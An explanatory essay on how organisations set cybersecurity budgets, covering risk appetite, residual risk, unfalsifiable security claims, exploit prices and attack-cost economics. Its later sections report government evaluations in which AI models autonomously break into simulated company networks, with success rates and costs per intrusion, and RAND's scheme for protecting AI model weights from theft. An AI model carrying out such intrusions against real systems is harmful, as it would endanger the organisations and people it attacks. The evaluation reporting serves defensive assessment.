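# Cybersecurity as a risk budget: how organisations decide what to spend when no amount guarantees safety

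## How an organisation handles computer security risk

Computer security, or cybersecurity, is the work of keeping unauthorised people out of computer systems and the data on them, and of keeping those systems running under attack. The work is never finished. Grosser and Burch (2023), in *A Risk-First Approach to Setting an Information Security Budget*, write that a firm could spend all its revenue on fortresses around its servers and attacks would still occur. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* contrasts this with the United States Secret Service, which has to protect the president every time. Security teams are more like a side in a sporting match, where both teams expect to concede some points.

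Every organisation must set a security budget. The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Secure Systems Development*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the central decision as "how much to spend on protection against what". Since no sum guarantees safety, the organisation is also deciding how much risk to accept. Much of the vocabulary for this decision comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose guidance many firms outside government also follow.

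### Vulnerabilities, threats, controls and breaches

A retailer that sells in shops and online might keep its customers' payment card details on its own servers. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, which Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, defines a vulnerability as a condition that lets a harmful event happen. The retailer's vulnerabilities might include a server that has missed a software update, or a clerk who would give a password to a persuasive caller. A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm the organisation, such as a criminal gang, a flood or an employee's mistake. Damage occurs only when a threat acts on a vulnerability.

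A breach is an incident in which an attacker gets into systems or data without permission. NIST's concept of cybersecurity risk also includes events with no attacker, such as a storm that cuts off a data centre.

A control is any measure that lowers the chance or the cost of a breach. Some controls prevent breaches, such as multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Others deter attackers, detect them once they are inside, or limit the damage afterwards, as backups do. Quinn and colleagues add compensating controls, which make up for weaknesses in other controls. These differences matter when money is short, because spending on backups, for example, won't keep an attacker out but may save a lot of money if one gets in.

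### The retailer's figures

Suppose the retailer faces a 20% chance each year of a serious breach, which would cost it $10 million in repairs, disruption and lost business. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $2 million a year. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real firm would have trouble establishing either the probability or the cost.

The same multiplication has several names. NIST calls it exposure, and Anderson uses the older term annual loss expectancy. Grosser and Burch write "expected annual cost", but they multiply the probability by the largest loss an insurer would expect to pay, so their result is too high if most breaches cost less than the worst one.

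An expected loss is an average, and the loss in any single year can be far from it. The retailer loses nothing in about four years out of five and $10 million in the other. In Anderson's sample entries for a bank, tellers steal cash 200 times a year at $3,240 a time, for an annual loss expectancy of $648,000. A large fraud through SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, would cost $50 million but happens once in 200 years, which comes to $250,000 a year. Teller theft has the higher expected loss, but only the SWIFT fraud could cost the bank $50 million in one day.

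### Who decides

The retailer's board of directors sets its risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the firm is willing to take to meet its objectives. Quinn and colleagues describe boards weighing cyber risk alongside market, labour and geopolitical risks, then setting limits on managers' capital and operating spending. Appetite statements tend to be broad, so managers turn them into narrower risk tolerances that can be checked. In NIST's example, the appetite is that email works for the large majority of the day, and the matching tolerance is that no interruption lasts more than five minutes during core hours.

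Below the board, the chief executive is responsible for the firm's overall performance. The finance chief controls the money and sees the competing demands on it. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) also assigns the finance chief, operating chief and chief risk officer the shared job of putting all the firm's risks on a common scale and, after talking to the business managers, setting thresholds for the most serious ones. The chief information security officer, or CISO, runs the security team, writes its policies and reports on the risks it finds.

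The risk owner is the manager who has authority over the affected business and answers for accepting whatever risk remains. For the retailer's card data, that would naturally be the head of online sales. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2022) describes the owner as the party who "owns the loss" if things go wrong. If a cloud company hosts the card database, it runs the system, but the risk belongs to the business unit that uses the data.

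It makes sense for the person who gains from taking a risk to own it, rather than the CISO. The head of online sales, for example, gains when a new checkout page launches a month early, so they ought to answer for the risk of launching early. Actual risk registers may not divide ownership this clearly. In the sample register published by Quinn and colleagues, the CISO owns the risks of attackers tricking staff and of company secrets leaking, while a procurement manager owns the risk from outside suppliers.

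A risk register is a document that records, for each risk, a description, the likelihood and impact, the response and its cost, and the owner's name. Anderson describes the register his university's governing body uses. Its members score each risk from 1 to 5 for both seriousness and probability, multiply the scores, argue in committee about how much existing precautions reduce the result, and assign a senior officer to each risk.

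A risk register does not determine how an organisation spends its money. In 2017 Britain's national register ranked pandemic influenza first, but the government concentrated on terrorism, which ranked several places lower. Anderson attributes this to the National Security Council, which the security and intelligence agencies dominated and the health secretary did not regularly attend. A firm whose CISO seldom meets the board could likewise neglect computer security even if its register ranks it highly.

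### The four responses to a risk

Once a risk is on the register, its owner can reduce it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Some definitions in NIST's *risk response* glossary entry also list "sharing", but transferring a risk nearly always means sharing part of a loss, so sharing doesn't need its own category.

The owner first asks whether the risk is already within tolerance. If it is, the owner may accept it, which means recording a decision not to reduce it further. Quinn and colleagues, in their 2022 guide, imagine a computer in an unattended reception area with a 75% chance of theft. The machine is worth $2,000 and holds nothing confidential, so the exposure is $1,500 and the owner leaves it there. The firm still has to monitor an accepted risk, because the next computer on that desk might hold customer files.

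An organisation avoids a risk by giving up the activity that creates it. In an example from the 2022 guide, a manufacturer faces a 37% chance that an outsider will tamper with its production machines over the internet, at a cost of $1 million. Its leaders have no appetite for risks to customers' trust, so they keep the machines off every other network and go without remote maintenance. The retailer could similarly delete card numbers after each sale, but customers would then have to retype them every time, and some would shop elsewhere.

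Transfer moves part of the loss to somebody else. Organisations usually do this through insurance, and they also commonly pay a specialist firm to handle card transactions. In the guide's example, a natural disaster has a 10% chance of cutting a company's communications, with a loss of $1.5 million, and the owner extends the company's insurance to cover it. Only the financial part of a loss can be transferred. After a breach, the retailer would still lose customers who no longer trusted it with their cards, even if an insurer refunded its costs.

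Most of a security team's work goes into reducing risk, which NIST calls mitigation. The specimen register includes an attack with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files and demands payment to unlock them. The listed response is to divide the internal network into compartments and improve the backups, at a cost of $3.7 million. The compartments limit how far an attacker can spread, and the backups shorten the recovery. Owners often combine responses, for example by reducing a risk and also buying insurance against it.

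The list omits ignoring a risk because that amounts to accepting the risk without deciding to. According to the 2022 guide, many incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know what risks managers below them were accepting.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place. Suppose the retailer's new controls halve the yearly chance of a serious breach to 10%, and a breach would still cost $10 million. The residual expected loss is then $1 million a year. If the retailer buys a policy that pays $4 million after a breach, its own expected loss falls to $600,000 a year, before counting the premium. The policy leaves the chance of a breach at 10% and makes customers no safer.

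Quinn and colleagues distinguish the residual risk a firm aims for from the residual risk it ends up with, and hold that the second should never exceed the first. If it does, the owner looks for more controls or reconsiders the activity. Otherwise, the owner accepts the remaining risk, in larger firms through a formal sign-off. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* points out that small businesses and startups may have to accept substantial risks because they cannot afford to address them.

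### Three things called a budget

A security budget usually means the money an organisation gives its security team each year for staff, software and outside services. Some firms also hold a risk reserve, which is money or working hours set aside in case a particular risk occurs. The 2022 guide describes several ways to spend a fixed sum. The simplest is to rank the risks from worst to least serious and pay for responses in that order until the money runs out. The firm has then accepted the remaining risks, even if nobody meant to.

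A risk budget is a stated amount of risk that an organisation agrees to tolerate and uses to decide on spending and on exceptions to its rules. The retailer's board might, for instance, accept at most a 10% yearly chance of a $10 million breach. If the chance is 20%, the firm is over its risk budget, and it must pay for more controls, stop storing card details, or admit that it will tolerate more risk than it said.

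Boards that want to set limits for losses of several sizes at once can use a curve that gives the yearly chance of losing at least each amount. Quinn and colleagues illustrate one for an imaginary organisation with about a 38% chance each year of losing $5 million or more.

A board can set a security budget and let that determine how much risk remains, or it can decide how much risk to accept and spend what that requires, at least until the cost becomes too high. Either way, it needs to know how risk changes with spending. The standard economic formula for how much to spend depends on the same relationship.

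Software engineers also use "budget" to mean an allowance of failures. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable services, describes an "error budget" for each service. The product's managers set a target, say that 99.999% of requests in a quarter should succeed. The remaining 0.001% is the allowance, so a fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail uses up a fifth of it. While some allowance remains, developers may release new features, which can cause more failures. When it runs out, releases stop and the engineers work on reliability. The scheme works only if the reliability team has the authority to halt a launch.

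Google does not aim for 100% reliability because each further improvement costs far more than the one before, sometimes a hundred times more, and users rarely notice the gain. Somebody on a 99% reliable smartphone cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one. The chapter gives the example of a service that earns $1 million. Raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that.

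The idea that some failure is tolerable also applies to security, but security failures are harder to measure. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day at a 99.99% target may fail 250 of them, and its engineers can watch the count rise. The retailer expects one serious breach every five years, so in a normal quarter there is nothing to count. Failures also differ in kind, as the same chapter shows with an application that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the fault promptly. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, which is closer to a breach of card data, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down.

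When the CISO asks for next year's money, the retailer's board cannot learn much from its breach record about whether the budget is enough. Grosser and Burch observe that the best and worst outcomes in security look the same, because nothing appears to happen whether the defences held or an attacker got in unnoticed. Even a year that really was free of breaches is weak evidence of good protection. If the yearly chance of a breach is 20%, the retailer will have a quiet year four times out of five. If the chance is 40%, it will still have one three times out of five, and a board that took the quiet year as proof of the lower figure would be underestimating its risk by half. Nor would a breach prove that protection was poor, since a firm within a 10% yearly risk budget should still expect one about every ten years.

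## The argument that security has no concrete goal

The retailer's board cannot tell from a quiet year whether its security budget is big enough. Several engineers and researchers have made the stronger claim that no budget could be big enough, because security work is never complete. Their argument has four premises.

1. A system is secure only if no attack on it works.
2. No finite amount of testing can show that no attack works.
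3. Attackers adapt, so protecting one part of a system sends them to another.
4. A year without a breach may be the result of good defences or of luck, and the year itself does not show which.
5. Therefore no level of spending marks the point at which an organisation has finished the job.

Simson Garfinkel and Gene Spafford open *Policies and Guidelines*, a chapter of their O'Reilly textbook *Practical UNIX and Internet Security*, by arguing that an organisation could spend unlimited time, money and effort on computer security and never solve the problem of accidental loss or deliberate disruption. They then say that security professionals should help organisations decide how much to spend, so they treat the lack of an end point as a reason to budget carefully.

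Michal Zalewski, then a security engineer at Google, was gloomier in his 2010 essay "Security engineering: broken promises". Lipton-Arena's post on the news site Slashdot, *Michal Zalewski On Security's Broken Promises*, quoted his charge that the field had failed to produce "even the most rudimentary, usable frameworks" for assessing the security of modern software. Zalewski thought security teams spent nearly all their effort reacting, by patching known flaws and hunting for malicious software.

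Two later papers supplied much of the reasoning behind the premises. Herley (2016) asked in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* what evidence could count against a security recommendation. Böhme (2024) asked in *Guarantees in Security* why flaws keep turning up in systems whose makers had good reason to trust them.

### A goal that consists of something not happening

*Practical UNIX and Internet Security* calls a computer secure when its users can rely on the machine and its programs to do what they expect, a definition O'Reilly repeats in a companion book on the web. A tester can't fully check this, because it covers everything the computer must not do, including things nobody has thought of.

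In *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a textbook chapter on the teaching site LibreTexts, Jerome Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek call security a negative goal. A designer who wants Alice to be able to read a file can ask her to try, and she will complain if she can't. If the goal is to stop Lucifer from reading the file, the designer must check every route he might take, and Lucifer has no reason to report one that works. Saltzer and Kaashoek compare this to proving that a bird species is extinct, which would take a search of the whole world, whereas finding one live bird proves that the species survives.

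Böhme explains why designers miss routes that an attacker could take. Nobody can list in advance everything a system must never do. For example, in 2018 Google released Markup, an Android tool that let users crop a picture before sharing it, perhaps to hide a card number. The tool left the cropped part's data in the file, and security researchers did not discover this until 2023. Designers also reason about a model of the system, such as its source code, while an attacker can exploit details that the model omits, such as the way a processor runs the code. Finally, designers rely on tools and suppliers that they have not checked themselves.

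There is also a mathematical limit. By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and Böhme accepts that such limits have never prevented progress.

He concludes that engineers must assume that any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. His evidence is a collection of systems that failed despite credible assurances. They show that each kind of oversight happens, which is all the premise requires, but not how often. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, one contestant, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox. Chrome alone has about 3.5 billion users.

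But aeroplanes also have a negative goal, which is not to crash. David LeBlanc, a Microsoft engineer, replied to Zalewski in *You don't have to be faster than the bear* that engineers try to build aircraft that seldom fall out of the sky, rather than aircraft that cannot possibly do so. A reader of another reply, *On "Security engineering: broken promises"* (2010) by David Mortman of the security research firm Securosis, added the example of jet engines. American regulators certified them against four-pound birds, and eight-pound geese then stopped both engines of US Airways flight 1549. Nobody can build an engine to withstand every possible bird, yet the regulators still had a concrete standard.

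Aviation also has to prove a negative, yet it has a concrete goal, so that difficulty cannot be why security lacks one. The difference has to lie in the attackers and in how little defenders learn from experience. Attackers change their methods in response to defences, whereas birds do not change in response to an engine passing its four-pound bird-strike test.

### Proof as a goal for one component

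Engineers can prove mathematically that a small piece of software has a stated property. This method, called formal verification, covers every possible run of the program, while testing covers only a sample. The best-known case is seL4, which is the small central part of an operating system. Its makers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The work has a definite end, when a computer has checked the last step of the proof.

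The engineers have finished a proof of the stated property under the stated assumptions. A proof published in 2013 showed that seL4 kept information confidential under a given policy. A few years later, researchers described Spectre, an attack on processors that save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Those guesses cause small differences in timing, from which an attacker can infer secrets. The proof did not cover timing, so an attacker could get around the guarantee even though the proof was still correct. Böhme also cites Bognar and colleagues, who found nine assumptions behind two provably secure designs and showed how to attack the designs through each one. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, deny that anyone can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks.

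Böhme answers by treating a proof as one stage in a cycle. Engineers verify the system and then attack it anyway. When an attack succeeds, they correct the assumption that let it through and verify the system again. Each round has a clear end, although nobody knows how many rounds there will be.

Cost has kept most commercial software out of this cycle. In *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security*, Gligor, Perrig and Basin (2023) write that defenders have rationally gone without proof because they could expect recovering from a breach to cost less than preventing one. Formal methods have since become much cheaper and recovery more expensive, so they argue for using these methods selectively. The retailer might buy proven code to encrypt its card numbers and treat that item as finished until somebody finds a new kind of attack, but it could not buy a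 similar proof that a clerk won't give a password to a persuasive caller.

### Attackers who adapt

Böhme writes that attackers go for the easiest opening and, when defenders close off a whole class of flaws, move on to the next easiest. Some spending may therefore not reduce risk by itself. Suppose a gang could get into the retailer's systems equally easily through an outdated server or by telephoning the clerk. Updating only the server or training only the clerk would leave the chance of a breach about the same, but doing both might reduce it a great deal.

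Attackers' ability to adapt is easily overstated. Herley points out that switching methods usually takes them some effort or money, and that because their knowledge and resources are limited, it is useful to treat attacks as matters of probability. Apple, for example, made the iPhone much harder to hack even though hackers kept adapting. For several years, hackers needed no more than a few weeks to "jailbreak" each new model, or remove Apple's restrictions on what it could run. In 2022, two researchers presenting the latest jailbreak told would-be beginners that it was already too late to start. The level of access that had once been enough for a jailbreak was now only a starting point, and the researchers needed another eight months after reaching it to make theirs work.

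Adaptation also makes a quiet year harder to interpret. Böhme notes that a system nobody has any incentive to attack may only appear to be secure. LeBlanc makes a similar point about software with few users, whose flaws do not matter until it becomes popular or its makers annoy somebody. A third possible explanation for the retailer's quiet year, besides good defences and luck, is that no capable attacker has wanted its card data yet. That could change if sales double, even with the same defences.

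### Why the list of measures only grows

Herley argues that claims about which security measures are necessary can be unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could prove them wrong. One example is the rule that a password needs at least eight characters to be secure. To refute it, somebody would have to produce a shorter password that no attacker will ever guess, and no amount of trouble-free use can establish that. Herley had used a six-letter password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a defender of the rule could always answer that the attack had not come yet.

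He defines Y as the set of everything that will avoid bad outcomes, and X as the set of everything that meets some condition, such as having eight characters. If the condition is necessary for security, every member of Y is also in X, so a counterexample would be a member of Y outside X. A breach shows that something is not in Y, but nobody can observe that something is in Y, so nobody can find a counterexample. By contrast, a single successful attack on a system that has a measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient.

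As a result, a newly discovered attack can put a measure on the list and no observation can take one off. Herley's example of where this leads is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each would have to memorise 4,525 bits, which is equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi. (The passwords account for 4,000 of those bits, and the rest record which password belongs to which account.)

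A CISO who accepted every claim of this kind would need an unlimited budget, and one who accepted only some would have no systematic way to rank them. Herley cites a survey by Ion and colleagues of 231 security experts, who disagreed widely about which advice for ordinary users mattered.

Weaker claims, such as "this measure improves security", can be just as hard to refute. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well unless a ship sinks, so equal outcomes do not show that lifeboats are useless. Herley's partial remedy is to state in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. For lifeboats, the test would be how many passengers survive when ships sink. The retailer's CISO could likewise predict that, among firms hit by ransomware, those that had practised restoring their backups will reopen sooner.

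The same remedy improves Mortman's reply to Zalewski. Mortman thought it disingenuous to fault a measure for being imperfect, since no security is perfect, and wanted people to ask whether a technology or process makes things better. He added that sometimes the solution is to accept the risk and make a note of it. Whether a measure makes things better is the right question for a budget, but anyone can claim that a favourite measure does. Mortman's own example holds up because people can observe the improvement. After Microsoft introduced its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices for its programmers, researchers had to work a lot harder to break its products. Some economists and engineers go further and define the goal in terms of the attacker's cost.

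### Two fields where a budget for failure works

An error budget like Google's can also count minutes of downtime. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. After a 30-minute outage on the tenth of the month, the engineers know they have 13.2 minutes left before releases must stop.

Payment fraud is a closer comparison, because criminals cause it. Suppose the retailer takes a million online orders a year and one in a thousand is fraudulent (these figures, like the retailer's others, are invented). It hears about most of the 1,000 fraudulent orders, because cardholders notice charges they did not make and their banks reclaim the money. The retailer could stop nearly all fraud by refusing every doubtful order, but it would turn away many genuine customers. It therefore tightens its checks only until further tightening would lose more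 in sales than it saved in fraud. The remaining fraud is a cost of doing business, and the finance chief can put a figure on it.

Suppose a supplier offers a filter that is meant to halve the fraud. The retailer can apply it to a random half of its orders and compare the two halves. By the usual statistical standards of a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the test would need about 94,000 orders, or five weeks of trade, plus the wait for complaints to come in.

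Suppose instead that the supplier offers a control meant to halve the yearly chance of a serious breach, from 20% to 10%. The retailer would need more than a century of its own records to confirm the improvement by the same standards, even if it knew that the old figure was exactly 20%. Both the attackers and the retailer's computers would have changed completely long before then.

Breaches are rare, and they can also go unnoticed. Users notice an outage and cardholders notice a false charge, but a thief who copies a card database leaves the original in place and may never reveal the theft. Ransomware is the exception, since the attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. Intruders also look for the weakest point, whereas disk failures are not deliberate. A service that was down for ten minutes last month will probably have about as much downtime next month if nobody changes it, but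 the rate of intrusions can jump as soon as attackers learn a new technique.

A fraud budget works even though fraudsters also look for weak points. When they find a gap in the filter, disputed orders rise within weeks, each order costs the retailer a modest sum, and the retailer adjusts the filter. An adversary alone therefore does not rule out a budget. Serious intrusions are harder to budget for because they are also rare, information about them is poor, and the losses are very large, so the retailer's first sign of a gap might be the $10 million breach.

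Firms can partly overcome the rarity of breaches by pooling their data. About 200 similar retailers with the control and 200 without it could show in a single year whether it works, provided that all of them detected and reported their breaches. Rarer attacks need much larger groups. Herley estimates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, showing that a countermeasure works would probably require observing millions of users for several years.

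### Comparing two budgets without a guarantee

The premises support the conclusion that security spending is never complete, but not the further claim that nobody can tell a better budget from a worse one. Suppose that spending $500,000 a year would cut the retailer's annual chance of a $10 million breach from 20% to 10%, and that a second $500,000 would cut it to 8%. The first sum would reduce the expected loss by $1 million a year, and the second by $200,000. A board that cares about expected loss should spend the first sum but not the second, and it can decide this without anyone declaring the system secure.

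Some comparisons do not need the probabilities. If two packages cost the same and are identical except that one has better backups, the board should choose that one.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended such trade-offs in his blog post *Does Risk Management Make Sense?* (2008). He wrote that risk management is "just a fancy term" for weighing costs against benefits, which businesses do all the time. He conceded that defenders often do not know how well their networks will keep attackers out or what a failure would cost. But a firm, he argued, has to make the trade-off anyway, and can choose only whether to base it on data or hunches. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Software Security* also treats software security as risk management, with the aim of producing code that is "as secure as necessary".

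Schneier cited insurers and financial trading firms as businesses that replace hunches with mathematics. His essay went online in October 2008, during the financial crisis, and several readers pointed out that such firms had just run into serious trouble using sophisticated models. Their objection is a reason not to trust a model too far, but it does not show that the firms would have done better with no estimates at all.

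Zalewski also criticised what organisations do in the name of risk management. Austin's (2012) review of his later book, *Tangled Web*, quotes his description of an attitude that "structured inadequacy is almost as good as adequacy". The criticism is fair when a firm fixes its budget first and then produces a risk calculation to excuse it. But calling a budget inadequate requires a standard of adequacy, and if the no-goal argument is right, the only standard available is a judgement about how much risk to tolerate. A firm that lets its risk estimates change its budget is doing what the argument requires.

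Whether anybody can make good estimates is a separate question. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2010) discussed a survey of attempts to quantify security. The survey's author found that nobody had succeeded yet, but was careful not to call the effort hopeless.

The argument does show that nobody can derive a budget from the idea of a secure system. The retailer's board has to choose how much risk to tolerate, because no engineer can discover the right figure for it. The argument also gives the board a reason to question some of the CISO's requests. "We are not secure without this" is true of any measure, since the firm would not be secure with it either, so the statement cannot justify one purchase over another. By contrast, the retailer could use a practice drill to check a claim such as "This will halve the time we need to reopen after a ransomware attack".

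## Setting the goal by what an attack costs

No amount of money makes a system impossible to break into, but money can make breaking in more expensive. Some defenders try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. Others choose a kind of attacker, such as criminal gangs or foreign intelligence services, and try to build a system that will withstand attacks from them. A security team could reach either goal.

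### When an attack pays

If an attempt costs C, has a probability q of succeeding, and brings in G when it succeeds, someone who attacks for money should go ahead only if q × G is greater than C. Equivalently, G must exceed C ÷ q, the average cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts.

Suppose a gang could sell the retailer's card numbers for $100,000, and each attempt costs $5,000 and works one time in ten. A success then costs the gang $50,000 on average, so the attack is profitable. If new controls cut the chance to one in 25, a success costs $125,000 and a sensible gang will look elsewhere. The retailer only has to raise the cost of a success above the gang's $100,000 gain, which is far less than the $10 million the retailer would lose. The retailer could also reduce that gain by keeping fewer card numbers.

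But the retailer cannot see the gang's accounts, and some attackers want revenge or secrets rather than money. Attackers can also spread their costs over many victims. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments software for spying on phones. Its leaked 2016 price list, reproduced in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), had a $500,000 installation fee, plus $650,000 for the first ten phones and $800,000 for another hundred. At those prices, spying on ten phones cost $115,000 per phone, and spying on 110 cost less than $18,000 per phone.

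### Prices for flaws and for expert time

An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. Brokers buy exploits for flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and sell them mainly to governments. The prices of these exploits seem to be an already available measure of C, since an attacker who cannot find a flaw could buy an exploit instead.

Most of the well-known exploit prices are offers, not confirmed sales. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised payments of up to $20 million. In the best-documented sale, Peter Williams, a former general manager at the US defence contractor Trenchant, stole eight exploits from the company and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million, or about $162,000 each. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* treats this as an example of brokers paying less than they advertise, typically 30–70%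 of the top figure. But $162,000 is less than 1% of $20 million, so the top offer was probably for a different kind of exploit.

The price of a single exploit may vary widely. In 2007, the researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux exploit to a US agency for $50,000. That agency had offered $80,000 on condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and another agency had offered $10,000.

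Prices also depend on how many exploits are for sale and how much money buyers have. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone ones for the first time (CERT-EU, 2019). It also cut one iPhone price from $1.5 million to $1 million, and its founder told reporters that iPhone exploits had flooded the market (9to5Mac). Better-funded brokers arrived later. One of them, Crowdfense, offers up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and $5 million for an Android one, according to ForkLog, which also reports that Apple and Google now update their software faster, so exploits stop working sooner. A rising price may therefore mean that phones have become harder to attack, that buyers have more money, or both.

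Software makers also publish prices through bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw so that the maker can fix it. Apple offers $2 million for an exploit that takes over a phone without any action by its owner (Schneier, 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*). *What Is a Bug Worth?* warns against comparing such rewards with brokers' prices, because the buyers want different things. A bounty programme pays for a flaw, a broker pays for a working exploit, and an intelligence service pays for the target's messages. Chinese agencies paid the hacking contractor i-Soon between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

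Few gangs would spend millions on an iPhone exploit to rob a shop, so the retailer would learn more from the cost of expert time. It could hire testers to attack its network and record how many hours they need. If they get in after 20 hours, the retailer knows that a skilled attacker needs no more than that. If they fail, it learns much less, because a better attacker might have succeeded. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimated that human experts would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, that labour would cost $4,000.

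### Levels of defence for classes of attacker

A defender can avoid some of these pricing problems by deciding whom to keep out. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, took this approach to protecting the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. It listed 38 ways of stealing AI model weights, and the experts estimated how feasible each was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each class has a matching security level, and RAND generally placed a protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers had more than a minimal chance of using the method it guards against. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes Level 1 as enough to stop amateurs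 at best, Level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and Level 5 as protection against a national government that has made the organisation a priority target.

An organisation can use a scheme like this to decide which defences to leave out. Eight of RAND's 38 attack methods are probably beyond the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A firm that has decided to withstand criminals and accept the risk from foreign states can reasonably spend nothing on defending against those eight. Its security team then has a list of measures it can finish, which it would not have if its goal were simply to be secure.

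A board still can't tell from the levels alone which one to choose. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the scheme to the ideas behind AI models, calls it conditional rather than prescriptive. The scheme sets out what protection against a given class of attacker would probably take, and somebody else must decide whether that protection is worth the money. The scores are also expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

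RAND gives a reason to distrust prices as well. An analyst might estimate that a certain kind of exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An intelligence service that already has one can reuse it for much less, so the full price greatly overstates the cost of its next attack. The same is true of a criminal group that already owns its tools.

### Breunig's spending rule

Defenders can now estimate what an attack costs from the bill for running an AI model that carries it out. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so capable at computer security tasks that Anthropic at first limited it to makers of critical software, so they could repair their systems before others caught up. When AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, it became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps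 on average.

AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes, or roughly 75 million words. The technology writer Drew Breunig put the price of that allowance at $12,500 an attempt. All ten attempts would therefore cost $125,000, or about $42,000 for each of the three successes. A human expert charging less than about $2,000 an hour would have been cheaper.

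Breunig was more struck by AISI's finding that models were still making progress when their tokens ran out. If a model keeps finding exploits for as long as somebody pays, he argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, defenders must spend more tokens looking for flaws in a system than attackers will. The title refers to proof of work, the method Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies use to choose who adds the next batch of transactions. Computers compete by guessing, and whoever pays for the most guesses is most likely to win. He expects software teams to add a third stage after writing and reviewing code, in which a model looks for flaws until the money runs out. The market value of an exploit would set that budget, since attackers would not knowingly spend more than an exploit is worth.

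The no-goal argument seems to exclude concrete rules like this one. If an exploit for the retailer's website is worth $100,000, the retailer should spend a little more than $100,000 searching for flaws before an attacker does.

The evidence for this rule is thinner than Breunig's wording suggests. AISI measured how far a model got through a weakly defended network built for it to attack. Breunig's rule is about searching software for unknown flaws, a different task that might reach diminishing returns much sooner. AISI also said its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

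### The $168 attack

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If an attempt still cost $12,500, a success now cost about $21,000 on average.

In December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI said it had planted no route in for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The quickest run cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the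 institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

The $42,000 and $168 figures measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that attacks became 250 times cheaper in eight months. The $42,000 is an average that includes the cost of seven failures and assumes that every attempt used its full allowance. The $168 is the median actual cost of the runs, none of which failed. The models and the networks also differed. Zero Energy was harder, so the division may understate the fall in price. But a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, and that made the later attack cheaper than it should have been.

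AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on the same network, and that comparison is sounder. The older model succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. By this measure, one new release cut the cost by about 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never got in, so AISI could not calculate a cost per success for it.

Neither $168 nor $42,000 is what a real gang would pay to rob the retailer. Nobody was defending either network, and AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using OpenAI's models for such attacks. A gang must also get into the network in the first place, sell what it steals and avoid arrest. Some targets also remain much harder to attack. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the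 model solved 39% of the challenges graded hard and none of those graded elite.

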